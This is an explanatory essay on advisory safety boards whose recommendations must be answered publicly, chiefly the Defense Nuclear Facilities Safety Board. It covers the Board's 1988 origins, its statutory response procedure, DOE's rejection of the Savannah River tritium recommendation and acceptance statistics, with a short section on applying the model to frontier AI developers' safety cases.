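# Independent safety boards whose advice must be publicly answered, and what they offer frontier AI

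## What these boards are and why Congress created them

Some US government safety boards can recommend changes but cannot order them or stop dangerous work. They study the work and send their recommendations to the official in charge. The main example is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, or "the Board"), which Congress created in 1988 to advise the Secretary of Energy on the nuclear weapons program's plants and laboratories. The Secretary may reject the Board's recommendations, but must reply by a statutory deadline and give reasons publicly.

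Under this advise-and-respond model, a board can only make recommendations, and the recipient must answer but may refuse to follow them. The requirement to answer is called a response duty. It is much weaker than a veto, the power to stop an activity until its operator has met an objection. The DNFSB has no veto, and neither do two bodies often mentioned alongside it. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP) advises the head of NASA, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and issues safety recommendations.

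An agency has no duty to respond to an ordinary advisory committee. *Key Elements of Effective Independent Oversight of DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (Peach, 1987), Senate testimony from Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes one such case. The Department of Energy (DOE) asked the Roddis panel, a group of outside nuclear experts, to review the safety of its N-reactor in Washington State. The panel raised fundamental problems and recommended improvements, almost all of which DOE's internal studies had already identified. Several months later DOE shut the reactor down ahead of schedule to upgrade its safety systems, so the advice may well have influenced the decision. But DOE had no duty to act on the recommendations or to tell Congress and the public why it had left any undone, and Peach warned that it might restart the reactor before dealing with all of them.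 According to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety*, a newer DOE body, the Advisory Committee on Nuclear Facility Safety, also fell short of GAO's criteria for independent oversight in 1988.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a regulator, is at the other extreme. It licenses civilian nuclear power plants, and a company cannot run one without a license. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Report to Congress on the Role of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety* (1998) defines regulating as controlling, directing or governing with the authority to penalize violations. The Board has no such authority. Congress also specified that nothing the Board does or fails to do in reviewing a new building may delay or prevent the Secretary from constructing it (statute text in Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2023).

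A response duty leaves the decision with the same official but makes a refusal public. The Secretary has to refuse by name and give reasons, which members of Congress, reporters and people who live near the plant can read and dispute. Peach thought that without some pressure of this kind an oversight board could easily turn into a "consultant-type" organization. Whether this scrutiny is enough to change decisions is an empirical question, and the circumstances in which Congress chose this design affect how widely the evidence applies.

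### A department that regulated itself

During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the Army hired private companies to run government-owned plants and let the project regulate its own nuclear safety. Both practices continued into the Cold War, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a history that the Library of Congress prepared under an agreement with the Board. In 1946 Congress gave the plants to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and told it both to produce weapons and to regulate the safety of producing them, without detailing how to regulate it. The commission held both roles for 29 years. Congress broke it up in 1974 and gave the licensing of civilian reactors to the NRC. The weapons plants got no outside regulator, and DOE inherited them along with the double role.

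By the late 1980s this complex had about 16 major installations and many smaller ones, spread over about a dozen states. Hanford alone, the plutonium site in Washington State, covered nearly 600 square miles. Offenhauer argues that the urgency of the arms race had made it acceptable to operate in secrecy and to put production ahead of safety. As the race slowed, both became harder to justify, and the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl reactor in the Soviet Union alarmed the public about nuclear technology in general.

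Meanwhile, auditors were documenting contamination from the plants. GAO's *Environmental Issues at DOE's Nuclear Defense Facilities* (1986) covered nine sites and reported that groundwater at eight of them contained radioactive or hazardous substances above the proposed standards. In testimony to Congress the following March, summarized as *Environmental, Safety, and Health Oversight of the Department of Energy's Operations* (1987), GAO said that some facilities were irreversibly contaminated and would need long-term care.

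Peach's examples bore more directly on who should decide. DOE had considered closing its Fernald plant in Ohio during the 1970s, so it made no capital improvements there. When production goals rose in the early 1980s, managers put output ahead of workers' safety and health on equipment that had become obsolete. In March 1987, GAO disclosed that the reactors at the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina might be unable to cool their cores in a serious accident. The contractor had cut the reactors' operating power the previous fall. DOE cut it again after the National Academy of Sciences, which was reviewing the reactors at DOE's request, judged the first reduction too small.

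The Academy also supplied the best evidence in DOE's favor, which the Senate Armed Services Committee quoted in its 1987 report. The Academy found that the contractors had excellent safety records, with no major reactor accidents and a record on lost workdays at least ten times better than that of US industry as a whole. However, a low injury rate is weak evidence about the risk of a rare failure in a reactor core.

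DOE resisted outside scrutiny at first. In 1981, GAO urged DOE to set up a separate internal safety office. DOE disagreed but created one in 1985. When GAO asked for outside reviewers in 1986, DOE replied that another level of oversight "would not provide any additional assurances" of safe operation. By June 1987, after the Savannah River disclosures, DOE had endorsed the idea of independent oversight, and the debate in Congress had shifted to what powers the overseer should have.

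### The strong bill and the law that passed

Senator John Glenn introduced the Nuclear Protections and Safety Act in April 1987. He told his colleagues that in the past "production has had the priority over safety concerns", and that Congress had demanded much more of civilian power plants than of DOE's plants. *Oversight of Worker Safety by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Blaine and Fox, 2019), a legal opinion by two of the Board's lawyers, quotes the hearing record at length.

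His bill would have created a far stronger board than the one that exists. As Peach explained it in October 1987, DOE would have had to carry out each recommendation or tell the board and Congress why not. If the board considered a recommendation important to public health and safety, DOE could decline it on only a few grounds. It could say the measure was technically or economically infeasible, and the President then had to certify his agreement to Congress or order DOE to comply. It could say it lacked the money, but then the facility had to close unless the President asked Congress for the funds. Otherwise, it needed a presidential exemption in the "paramount national security interest", which could last up to a year and be renewed.

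This came close to a veto. The board could not have ordered a plant closed, but an unfunded recommendation would have closed it by default, and only the President could have prevented that. GAO held in both June and October that the bill passed its five tests for effective oversight. Four of the tests were independence, technical expertise, the ability to review facilities as needed, and public access to findings. The fifth, in the summary of GAO's June testimony, *Key Elements of Effective Independent Oversight of DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1987), was clear authority to force DOE to comply. By October, Peach described it as authority to require DOE to "address" recommendations. The change may be only in wording, since GAO held both times that the bill passed.

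The Senate Armed Services Committee, under Sam Nunn, agreed that a board was needed but rejected the proposed mechanism. Its version left the Secretary with final responsibility for accepting or declining advice, and after negotiations between the House and Senate in 1988, that principle became law in the annual defense authorization act. The Secretary may reject a recommendation in whole or in part. If budget limits make a recommendation impracticable, the Secretary must report this to the President and Congress, and the plant keeps running. The Board sends a recommendation to the President only when it finds an imminent or severe threat to public health or safety. The legal standard for its recommendations is "adequate protection" of public health and safety, a phrase Congress borrowed from civilian nuclear law.

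The obligation to answer was what remained of Glenn's scheme, and the committee seems to have considered it the most important part. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Board Mission and Functions* lists goals taken from the committee's report, and the one marked "above all" was to identify serious threats, raise them to the highest levels of authority and inform the public. GAO noted that the new law had many of the features it had recommended, and added that it was "too soon to tell how effective the board can be". The Board began work on October 18, 1989, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* (1991).

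### Why Congress withheld a veto

One reason was accountability. The Secretary answers to the President and Congress for both the weapons and the safety of the people who make them, and the Armed Services Committee designed the outside body to inform the Secretary's judgment without replacing it. The Board later argued that a regulator would relieve DOE of part of its responsibility, and that DOE would then treat safety as a separate objective belonging to someone else.

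Weapons production weighed more heavily in the debate. In the late 1980s officials did not know how much production capacity the country would still need. Offenhauer reports that policymakers feared full regulation would amount to "unilateral disarmament", because outsiders would impose delay and expense in the name of safety. They also doubted that ordinary regulation suited such complex technical questions. But they needed to reassure an alarmed public, so the compromise was a board with enough standing to be credible but too little power to insist on safety upgrades at the expense of essential production.

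The fullest defense of this choice comes from the Board itself, which had an interest in the outcome. In 1997 Congress asked the Board what its role should be if an outside regulator began regulating DOE's weapons plants, and in its 1998 report the Board argued against outside regulation. It wrote that licensing brings adversarial hearings and court appeals, which opponents of nuclear weapons could use to cripple the program. Much of this was prediction, but the Board's argument about penalties holds up better because it depends only on who owns the plants. Fining DOE would only move public money away from the safety work the public wanted, and denying it a license would halt a program that the President and Congress had ordered.

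Informed people disagreed about whether the Board should remain advisory. In December 1995 an advisory committee under John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman, and Gerard Scannell, a former head of the federal workplace safety agency, recommended that either the NRC or a restructured DNFSB regulate safety at all DOE nuclear facilities. A year later Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that she would seek legislation to give the job to the NRC, and the NRC voted in favor in 1997. The Board nevertheless remains advisory.

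### NASA's panel, and the two bodies side by side

ASAP is twenty years older and came out of a single accident, the January 1967 fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft that killed three astronauts. In the NASA authorization act of 1968, Congress created the panel to review safety studies and operations plans "referred to it" and to advise NASA's Administrator on hazards and on the adequacy of safety standards. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, Congress added management and safety culture to the panel's remit and required it to report every year to the Administrator and to Congress. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)* sets out these duties for the panel, and none of them requires the Administrator to reply.

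NASA classes the panel as a senior advisory committee, and it works under the general federal law on advisory committees. Its members meet publicly each quarter and gather facts at NASA centers and contractors' sites. Susan Helms, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, chaired the panel when NASA released the panel's latest annual report in February 2026.

Congress created the DNFSB as an independent agency with five seats. The President fills them, with the Senate's consent, from civilians who are respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three members may belong to one party. Members serve five-year terms and may not work for DOE or have significant financial ties to it or its contractors. However, *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, includes the complaint that the White House has not nominated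 enough members.

The law caps the Board's staff at the equivalent of 130 full-time employees. The trade publication Exchange Monitor put the number at about 110 in 2019, and *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a tally by the watchdog group OpenTheBooks, lists 114 for 2024. The Board spent about $127 million in its first nine years, an average of less than $15 million a year. In the mid-1990s the NRC estimated that regulating DOE would take 1,100 to 1,600 additional staff and $150 million to $200 million a year. That estimate covered all of DOE's nuclear facilities, while the Board oversees only the defense ones, so the actual difference is smaller than these figures suggest, but still large.

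### Frontier AI developers and safety cases

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Safety Analysis Report was a close equivalent at the weapons plants. The contractor running a facility wrote the report to show that its design, construction and operation were safe. GAO pointed out that DOE then approved the report, mostly through its own field offices. GAO found that some reports made little or no comparison with safety criteria, that contractors analyzed accidents in different ways, and that some reports had not been approved at all. Peach wanted Congress to give the new board a specific duty to review these reports and publish recommendations, which DOE would accept or rebut.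 A board could review AI developers' safety cases in the same way, since the company that wants to release a system also writes the argument for its safety.

Would such a board change what frontier AI developers do if their executives had to answer it in public? Would it change what regulators do if it advised the agencies that oversee those companies? The Board's history makes these questions hard to separate, because the law describes the Secretary of Energy as both "operator and regulator" of the plants. The Secretary therefore answers a recommendation both as the party doing the hazardous work and as the party overseeing it. In AI, private companies do the work, and a government agency would oversee it. Some of the reasons for withholding a veto also don't apply to AI, because a fine on a company, unlike a fine on DOE, takes money from its owners.

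## How a recommendation reaches the Secretary of Energy and must be answered

Section 2286d of Title 42 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to answer the Board's recommendations. Congress enacted it in 1988 and amended it in 2013. It covers every step from the Board's draft to the completion of the work and sets deadlines for most of the Secretary's steps.

### From draft to final decision

The Board must send the Secretary a draft, with its findings and supporting data, at least 30 days before it issues a recommendation. The Secretary has 30 days to comment and may ask the Board for more time. The Board may then issue the final version, but it doesn't have to.

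Once the Secretary has the final version, the Board must promptly publish it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, along with the Secretary's related letters, and take public comments for 30 days. Within 45 days of publication, the Secretary must tell the Board in writing whether DOE accepts or rejects the recommendation, in whole or in part, and what it will do. The Board may extend this deadline by up to 45 days. The Secretary must publish the response when sending it to the Board, and the public then has 30 days to comment on it. The Board may hold hearings, and it must pass every comment it receives to the Secretary.

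If the Secretary rejects any part of a recommendation, the Board must either reaffirm or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasoning behind it and send a written report to the Armed Services Committee, the Appropriations Committee and one energy committee in each house of Congress. The Board cannot appeal the final decision, but it can issue a new recommendation.

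The Department of Energy's *Interface Manual*, which predates the 2013 amendment, put a senior manager in charge of the team that wrote DOE's response to a recommendation. The team had to consider costs, public comments and the effect on DOE's other programs. It also had to be careful about accepting a recommendation without qualification, because the Board would take that as agreement with the Board's reading of the recommendation and would ordinarily object if DOE later retreated. Before DOE rejected a recommendation, managers were to brief at least one Board member on DOE's concerns, and the letter had to identify DOE's substantive differences with the recommendation.

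### What Congress changed in 2013

Until an amendment in January 2013, the process began with the final recommendation, which the Board published promptly after the Secretary received it. The amendment added the draft stage to keep the Secretary informed and give DOE a chance to comment. It also required the Board to publish the Secretary's correspondence along with the recommendation and added the two energy committees to the list of recipients in Congress.

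The draft stage lets DOE correct mistakes about its own plants before they appear in an official notice, and start repairs early. It also adds at least a month during which the public isn't told about the draft. The duty to publish covers only final recommendations, so if DOE's comments persuaded the Board to drop a draft, section 2286d would not require anyone to disclose it. Congress seems to have expected some suspicion about its motives, because it added a note, printed in the U.S. Code, saying that the 2013 changes should not be construed to cause a reduction in nuclear safety standards.

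### Implementation plans and exits

DOE has 90 days after publishing the final decision to send the Board a plan for implementing whatever the Secretary accepted. The Secretary can take another 45 days by notifying the Board and the six committees of the reasons. DOE must then finish carrying out the plan within a year of sending it. If the work will take longer, the Secretary must tell the committees why and when it will finish, but the law sets no limit on the new date.

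The Secretary can also set aside a recommendation after accepting it, either because the budget makes it impracticable or because carrying it out would affect DOE's ability to meet the annual requirements for the nuclear weapons stockpile. In either case the Secretary must report the decision to the President and the committees but doesn't need anyone's approval.

The publication duties also do not apply to classified information, or to certain other nuclear information that the Secretary has restricted by order.

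When the Board determines that a recommendation concerns an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it skips the ordinary procedure, including the draft, and sends the recommendation to the Secretary of Energy and the President at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Energy advises the President, who makes the decision. The Board must promptly publish its recommendation after the President receives it, and the President must promptly give the committees the decision and the reasons for it. This is the Board's strongest power because it can bring a dispute to the President without DOE's consent. Congress set no deadline for the President's decision.

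### No penalty, and little for a court to review

Several ordinary steps lack a deadline too. The law sets no time limit for the Board to issue a recommendation after sending the draft, or to reaffirm one after the Secretary rejects it. It also sets no limit on how long the Secretary may take, after the final decision, to publish the reasons and report to Congress.

DOE also faces no fine or work stoppage at the plant for missing the deadlines that do exist. A Secretary who fails to answer has not accepted the recommendation, so the plant carries on as before.

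It is less certain whether a court could review a refusal. The statute's only sentence about courts applies the judicial-review chapter of federal administrative law to "the activities of the Board" (U.S. Code, section 2286f) and does not mention the Secretary. But that chapter covers federal agencies in general, including DOE, so the omission does not exempt the Secretary from judicial review. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency to take a specific step that the law requires, and a written answer within 45 days looks like such a step.

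A reasoned refusal would be much harder to challenge in court. Section 2286d doesn't say when the Secretary must accept a recommendation, so a judge would have little basis for reviewing the refusal, and a refusal doesn't change anyone's legal obligations. The most likely inference from the wording is that a court could make the Secretary answer but could not overturn the answer. A refusal by the President would be even harder to challenge, since the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act.

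### The tritium hazard at Savannah River

Recommendation 2019-2 went through every stage a rejected recommendation can reach. It concerned the buildings at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina where DOE processes tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosive power of nuclear weapons. ExchangeMonitor's *Energy Dept. Again Rejects DNFSB Tritium Recommendation* (2020) explains that DOE makes tritium in a civilian power reactor, then harvests and bottles it at Savannah River for the weapons.

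Breathing tritium gas does little harm because the body does not retain it. A fire turns the gas into water vapor, which the lungs and skin absorb quickly. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendation 2019-02* (2019), the vapor gives a dose 15,000 to 20,000 times higher than the same amount of gas would. The Board was worried about building-wide fires, explosions, dropped crane loads and earthquakes.

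DOE's safety analysis rated several of these accidents "unlikely", a category that runs from one chance in 100 per year to one in 10,000. Over a 50-year life, the chance of at least one such accident is 1 − (1 − p)^50, where p is the yearly chance, or about 40 percent at the top of the range and 0.5 percent at the bottom. The range is so wide that the Board could assess the risk only qualitatively.

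Calculations from 2008 put the worst-case dose at 6,300 rem for workers in neighboring areas, which analysts normally estimate at 100 meters from the release. People outside the site would receive about 2 to 13 rem. Newer calculations for some accidents exceeded 18,000 rem for the workers. Tritium gives its dose over days or weeks, and the Board's staff calculated that a total of 250 rem would kill about 1 percent of the people exposed if nobody treated them, and 750 rem would kill about half. Hundreds of workers occupied the surrounding area, and a training building with a cafeteria stood about 300 meters away. The site's most demanding drills had assumed doses below 5 rem.

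The Board had been raising this hazard since 1992. By 1999, and again by 2011, it found that safety controls DOE had added were later downgraded or proved ineffective. In November 2011 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons program, promised a new analysis and a review of the controls. The contractor submitted the resulting safety analysis, the modern form of the Safety Analysis Report, in July 2017 and a revised version in November 2018, and DOE was still reviewing it in 2019. The contractor's supporting study found that for some events the available controls "either did not exist and/or were insufficient".

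The Board's recommendation had three parts. DOE should quickly reduce the danger, for example by keeping less tritium in the buildings or fewer people near them. It should find lasting controls that would prevent such accidents or limit the doses. Meanwhile, it should check whether the site and the local hospitals could handle a large number of contaminated people.

### DOE's reasons for refusing

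DOE received the draft on February 11, 2019. In comments signed by NNSA's administrator, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, it argued that work already under way made a recommendation unnecessary and that responding to one would divert resources from that work. The Board issued the recommendation anyway on June 11. The Department of Energy's *DOE Response to Recommendation 2019-2 of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2019) shows that Gordon-Hagerty rejected it in full on September 10, largely repeating the arguments in her comments. According to *In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation* (2019), by the local watchdog group SRS Watch, DOE had never before rejected a Board recommendation.

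Gordon-Hagerty listed steps that DOE regarded as meeting each part of the recommendation. The contractor had reduced the tritium in the buildings and had a plan with 19 commitments to reduce the risk to nearby workers. DOE expected to approve the new safety analysis in 2019. A new Tritium Finishing Facility, built to withstand earthquakes, would replace an aging building. The emergency team ran about 50 drills a year. Even if every building released all its tritium within 20 minutes, people outside the site would receive a dose below DOE's guideline of 25 rem.

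Her comments on the draft also criticized the worst-case doses. She argued that DOE's analysts assume the worst at each step to choose safety equipment, and never meant the results as forecasts. The contractor's best estimate for a full fire was more than 25 times lower. The objection is fair but does not settle the matter, because 6,300 rem divided by 25 is still about 250 rem, the level at which the Board's staff expected the first deaths. The true dose might be lower still, since the best estimate did not account for a large fire carrying smoke upward. But if the same factor applies to the newer figure of 18,000 rem, the dose would be about 720 rem.

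Because DOE's reasons were published, outsiders could check them, and some were weaker than they looked. The September letter described the replacement building as an "ongoing major construction project". But ExchangeMonitor reported in January 2020, from DOE's budget request, that DOE planned to break ground in the mid-2020s and start handling tritium there in the early 2030s. When DOE sent its report to Congress in June 2020, the safety analysis it had expected to approve in 2019 was still "nearing completion".

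### Whether workers count as the public

The law requires adequate protection of "public health and safety". In May 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, which set new rules for its dealings with the Board and defined that phrase as the health and safety of people beyond a site's boundaries. The tritium case depended almost entirely on this definition, because the people who would receive fatal doses were on site and the calculated dose to anyone outside was below the guideline.

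The Board's lawyers concluded that its authority also covered workers. Three of the four Board members endorsed that opinion in February 2019, but the chairman, Bruce Hamilton, did not, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Chair Won't Endorse Legal Opinion Endorsing Board Oversight of DOE Workers* (2019). After DOE rejected the recommendation, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2019) called a public meeting for October 28. It asked DOE to explain how the decision related to Order 140.1 and why DOE had accepted another recommendation that year, about the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, but not this one.

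The Board reaffirmed the recommendation on December 5, in a letter that Hamilton signed. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2019) wrote that the refusal might have to do with who would be hurt. It recalled that a senior DOE official had said at an August 2018 hearing that DOE might reject a formal recommendation about worker safety at the tritium buildings. In the January 3, 2020 letter that served as the Secretary's final decision, Gordon-Hagerty denied that the Board's jurisdiction had influenced DOE. She argued that workers had adequate protection and that their risk was comparable to or lower than other normally accepted industrial risks, but she gave no figures for that comparison.

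The letters do not establish DOE's motive. The official's remark makes the Board's suspicion reasonable, but DOE did defend its treatment of workers on the merits and kept to that position afterward. Leone (2020), in *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle*, described DOE's later report as another attempt to avoid a legal fight over the question. Congress had already sided with the Board on December 20, 2019, when the annual defense authorization act added the health and safety of employees and contractors at the plants to the Board's mission.

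The rest of the disagreement was about what adequate protection requires. Operators "credit" some safety controls, which means that the safety analysis relies on them and the operator must keep them to a set standard. DOE counted uncredited controls, which lack that assurance, toward adequate protection, along with training and emergency programs. The Board replied that other high-hazard plants across DOE had credited controls for accidents of this size, and that DOE had not disputed its technical analysis. It acknowledged that DOE's plans were aimed at the right problems, but nobody had shown that they would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DOE had not committed to several of them, and many would take years.

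### The time it took

The table sets the statutory time for each step against the dates for Recommendation 2019-2.

| Step | Time the law allows | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DOE comments on the draft | 30 days, or longer if the Board agrees | DOE received the draft on February 11, 2019, and the Board extended the deadline to April 12 |
| Board issues the recommendation | At least 30 days after the draft, with no upper limit | June 11, 2019 (120 days after the draft) |
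| Board publishes it | "Promptly" | June 19 (8 days) |
| Secretary accepts or rejects | 45 days from publication, plus up to 45 | September 10 (83 days) |
| Secretary publishes the response | At the same time | October 2 (22 days late) |
| Board reaffirms or revises | No limit | December 5 (86 days after the rejection) |
| Secretary makes the final decision | 30 days | January 3, 2020 (29 days) |
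| Secretary publishes the reasons | No limit | June 11, 2020 (160 days after the decision) |
| Implementation plan | 90 days, plus up to 45 | None, because DOE accepted nothing |

The final decision came 326 days after the draft. It would have come after 105 days if both sides had used only the basic periods of 30, 45 and 30 days, with no gaps between them. The public did not get official notice of the decision and its reasons until June 11, 2020, exactly a year after the Board issued the recommendation. DOE's chronicle of the correspondence, *Recommendation 2019-2, Safety of the Savannah River Site Tritium Facilities*, dates the report to Congress June 12.

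Most of the delay came in steps that have no legal deadline. The process took 486 days from the draft to the published reasons. If DOE's comments arrived on April 12, about 170 of those days fell within periods that the law limits, and more than 310 did not. The Board used nearly half of the time that had no limit, before issuing the recommendation and again before reaffirming it. The longest single gap was DOE's, between deciding and publishing. Gordon-Hagerty signed the notice on April 6, according to the Department of Energy's *Notice of Availability of the Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final* (2020), and it appeared two months later.

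DOE met the numbered deadlines for its decisions only with two extensions. It requested both within a few days of the deadline, and the Board granted each one two days after the deadline had passed. DOE faced no consequences. The dates for the second extension come from the Board's case page, *Safety of the Savannah River Tritium Facilities*.

The Secretary also took little direct part in the response. Rick Perry signed the first request for more time, but Gordon-Hagerty, who headed the agency that ran the plant, signed the comments, the rejection and the final decision. The delegation was lawful, and she knew the subject, but the Armed Services Committee had wanted serious threats to reach the highest levels of authority.

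### After the final refusal

The Board kept working on the problem without a formal recommendation in force. On June 24, 2020, it sent Secretary Dan Brouillette a staff evaluation of the improvements NNSA had cited when it refused the recommendation. SRS Watch (2020) reported that the evaluation was critical of the steps DOE had taken. The Board's case page still lists the recommendation as open.

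Because of the refusal, the Board got no implementation plan. In its letter of reaffirmation, the Board warned that without one, DOE's improvements would "avoid formal scrutiny and accountability". DOE would have had to carry out a plan within a year or explain the delay to Congress. On October 4, 2023, the Board instead asked for a yearly report and briefing on DOE's progress in upgrading safety systems and protecting nearby workers.

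The report for 2026 was due on April 4. It had not arrived by April 29, when the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) wrote to Secretary Chris Wright about overdue items in a letter signed by Board member Patricia Lee. Some career DOE officials had attributed the department's silence on certain requests to the Board's lack of a quorum, the number of members it needs to act formally. Lee replied that DOE had a duty to cooperate even without a quorum. She asked DOE to send its plan for the overdue items within 30 days and wrote that the Board would report any that remained unresolved to Congress in July.

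## How often the recommendations were accepted and carried out

The Department of Energy's *Recommendation Documents* lists 63 Board recommendations, numbered from 1990 to 2023, and marks 60 of them closed and three open. DOE rejected only the tritium recommendation (2019-2) outright and accepted the other 62 at least in part. But some of those acceptances committed DOE to very little, and DOE took many years to carry out others. The Board has also made far fewer recommendations since 1994.

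### The count since 1990

| Years | Recommendations | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 31 | 0 |
| 1995–1999 | 8 | 0 |
| 2000–2004 | 8 | 0 |
| 2005–2009 | 5 | 0 |
| 2010–2014 | 6 | 0 |
| 2015–2019 | 3 | 1 |
| 2020–2024 | 2 | 2 |

Nearly half of the recommendations date from the Board's first five years. DOE's list has one for 2015, none for 2016 through 2018, two for 2019, one for 2020 and one for 2023. These years come from DOE's numbering and can differ slightly from the dates of issue. For example, the Board issued Recommendation 2023-1 in January 2024, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review of how the Board is managed.

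Offenhauer reports that in the Board's first two decades the Secretary accepted every formal recommendation and wrote an implementation plan for each. For later years, the number accepted depends partly on who is counting. Recommendation 2010-2 concerned the mixing system in a plant that DOE is building at Hanford to treat radioactive tank waste. The Board read DOE's answer as rejecting two parts of it, which asked DOE to check its computer model of the mixing against nearly full-scale tests and to show that operators could take representative samples. DOE replied in the Federal Register (2011) that it agreed the model had to be accurate but had not yet concluded that it needed those tests, and that it was still working out with the Board's staff what "representative" meant.

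According to the Department of Energy's *About Board Recommendations*, a recommendation closes when the department has finished its plan and resolved the safety issue. The page listed 49 recommendations from 1990 to 2007, of which 36 were closed and 13 were open. The Board issued only four of the 49 after 2002, so at least nine of the open ones were about five years old or more. More recent cases have also taken years.

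| Recommendation | Issued | Accepted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012-1, plutonium left in a Savannah River building | May 2012 | July 2012 | DOE finished in June 2020, after 8 years and 1 month |
| 2012-2, flammable gas in Hanford waste tanks | September 2012 | January 2013 | DOE finished in November 2019, after 7 years and 2 months |
| 2019-1, accidents without adequate controls at Pantex | February 2019 | April 2019 | Board closed it in January 2025, after 5 years and 11 months |
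| 2020-1, nuclear safety rules | February 2020 | In part in June 2020, in full in September 2021 | Open |
| 2023-1, moving radioactive material within sites | January 2024 | 2024 | Open |

The Department of Energy (2021) told Congress that the issues are generally too broad and complex for the one year the law allows for a plan.

GAO tracks its own advice by the share of recommendations an agency has implemented after five years. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports 73 percent for DOE and 77 percent for the whole government. None of the four Board recommendations in the table that are more than five years old would have counted as implemented by this measure. The comparison is a little unfair to DOE, because one Board recommendation can require a very large amount of work. DOE's plan for Pantex contained 69 actions, and DOE had finished 46 of them by September 2020, about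 14 months after it sent the first version.

### Why the numbers fell

Much of the Board's early work concerned plants that have since stopped operating. Five of the first 31 recommendations, and none of the later ones, concerned Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for weapons. Other early recommendations concerned restarting the reactors at Savannah River. Offenhauer dates the end of weapons production to 1992, after which the Board turned to storing surplus nuclear material safely and dismantling weapons. The Board also began with broad recommendations on safety standards, training and inspections, which it did not have to repeat every year.

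This explains the drop from five recommendations in 1994 to two in 1995 fairly well, but not the last decade, when hazards were not obviously shrinking. In 2025 GAO counted about 100 defense nuclear facilities at 10 active sites and noted that DOE was expanding the weapons complex and speeding up its work. Several of the Board's recent concerns, including the tritium buildings and aging infrastructure, come from old plants that DOE still uses.

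Conflict within the Board is a better explanation for the gap after 2015. Two 2018 assessments described in GAO's review found that divisive relationships among the members had damaged the Board's work with DOE and Congress. One was by the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises government agencies, and the other by the NRC's inspector general, who also audits the Board. Empty seats cannot explain the gap, because the Board had all five members throughout 2016 and 2017 and issued no recommendations, then issued two in 2019, when its membership fell to three. However, three years are too few to prove that the conflict caused the gap.

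Everyone who was on the Board in 2018 has since left, and the staff's engagement score rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 in 2024. Even so, the Board has issued only two recommendations since 2019. It lost its quorum in January 2025, which helps explain why it has issued none since then, but not why it issued so few before.

Some recommendations may also never have got past the draft stage. Outsiders cannot tell how many, because neither agency has to disclose a dropped draft. The Board issued 16 recommendations in the 12 years before Congress added the draft stage in January 2013 and six in the next 12 years, but the numbers were falling long before 2013.

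The Board can also write to DOE without making a recommendation. A letter may include a reporting requirement, which obliges DOE to send a report or give a briefing by a set date, but not to accept or reject anything. In fiscal year 2024 the Board sent 20 letters with technical reports that identified safety issues, and 10 of them contained reporting requirements.

A letter from the Board can get results quickly. In August 2019 the Board wrote about a new ventilation system at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository for radioactive waste in New Mexico. The dampers meant to seal off contaminated air took 60 seconds to close, but by one calculation the air could reach the surface in 41. DOE answered in December that the dampers could close in 30 seconds or less. It also promised to install an interlock between two sets of fans before it started the second set, so the fans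 could not push contaminated air up the wrong shaft.

DOE listed eight reporting requirements for fiscal year 2020 and answered five of them within 45 to 115 days. The tritium recommendation took 326 days to reach a final decision. A letter is therefore a sensible choice for a narrow technical question, and the Board probably shifted some of its work into letters. Measuring that shift would require a count of the Board's letters in the early 1990s, which GAO's review does not include.

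However, letters depend on the cooperation of the Department of Energy (DOE). DOE reported completing responses to 13 reporting requirements in fiscal year 2025. In July 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that DOE had responded to only three of the requirements that came due or remained outstanding in the first half of the year. DOE had missed the January 31 deadline for the annual report on preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions and an April deadline to respond to the Board's investigation of how contractors checked the quality of weapon safety components at Pantex.

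### What counts as adequate protection

Recommendation 2010-1, issued on October 29, 2010, concerned what DOE must show before it can claim adequate protection. DOE's analysts start with a severe accident, ignore the controls that would limit it, and estimate the dose to someone at the site boundary. They compare the result with the 25 rem guideline to decide whether the plant needs "safety class" equipment, which must meet the strictest standards. DOE and the Board agreed on this method but disagreed about whether the equipment then had to bring the dose below 25 rem.

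The Board wanted the Secretary, Steven Chu, to affirm that it did. It also wanted a formal plan for any plant that fell short, and wanted DOE to write Standard 3009, its standard for safety analysis, into its nuclear safety regulation. The standard was only a "safe harbor", meaning that a contractor that followed it satisfied the regulation, but DOE could approve a different method.

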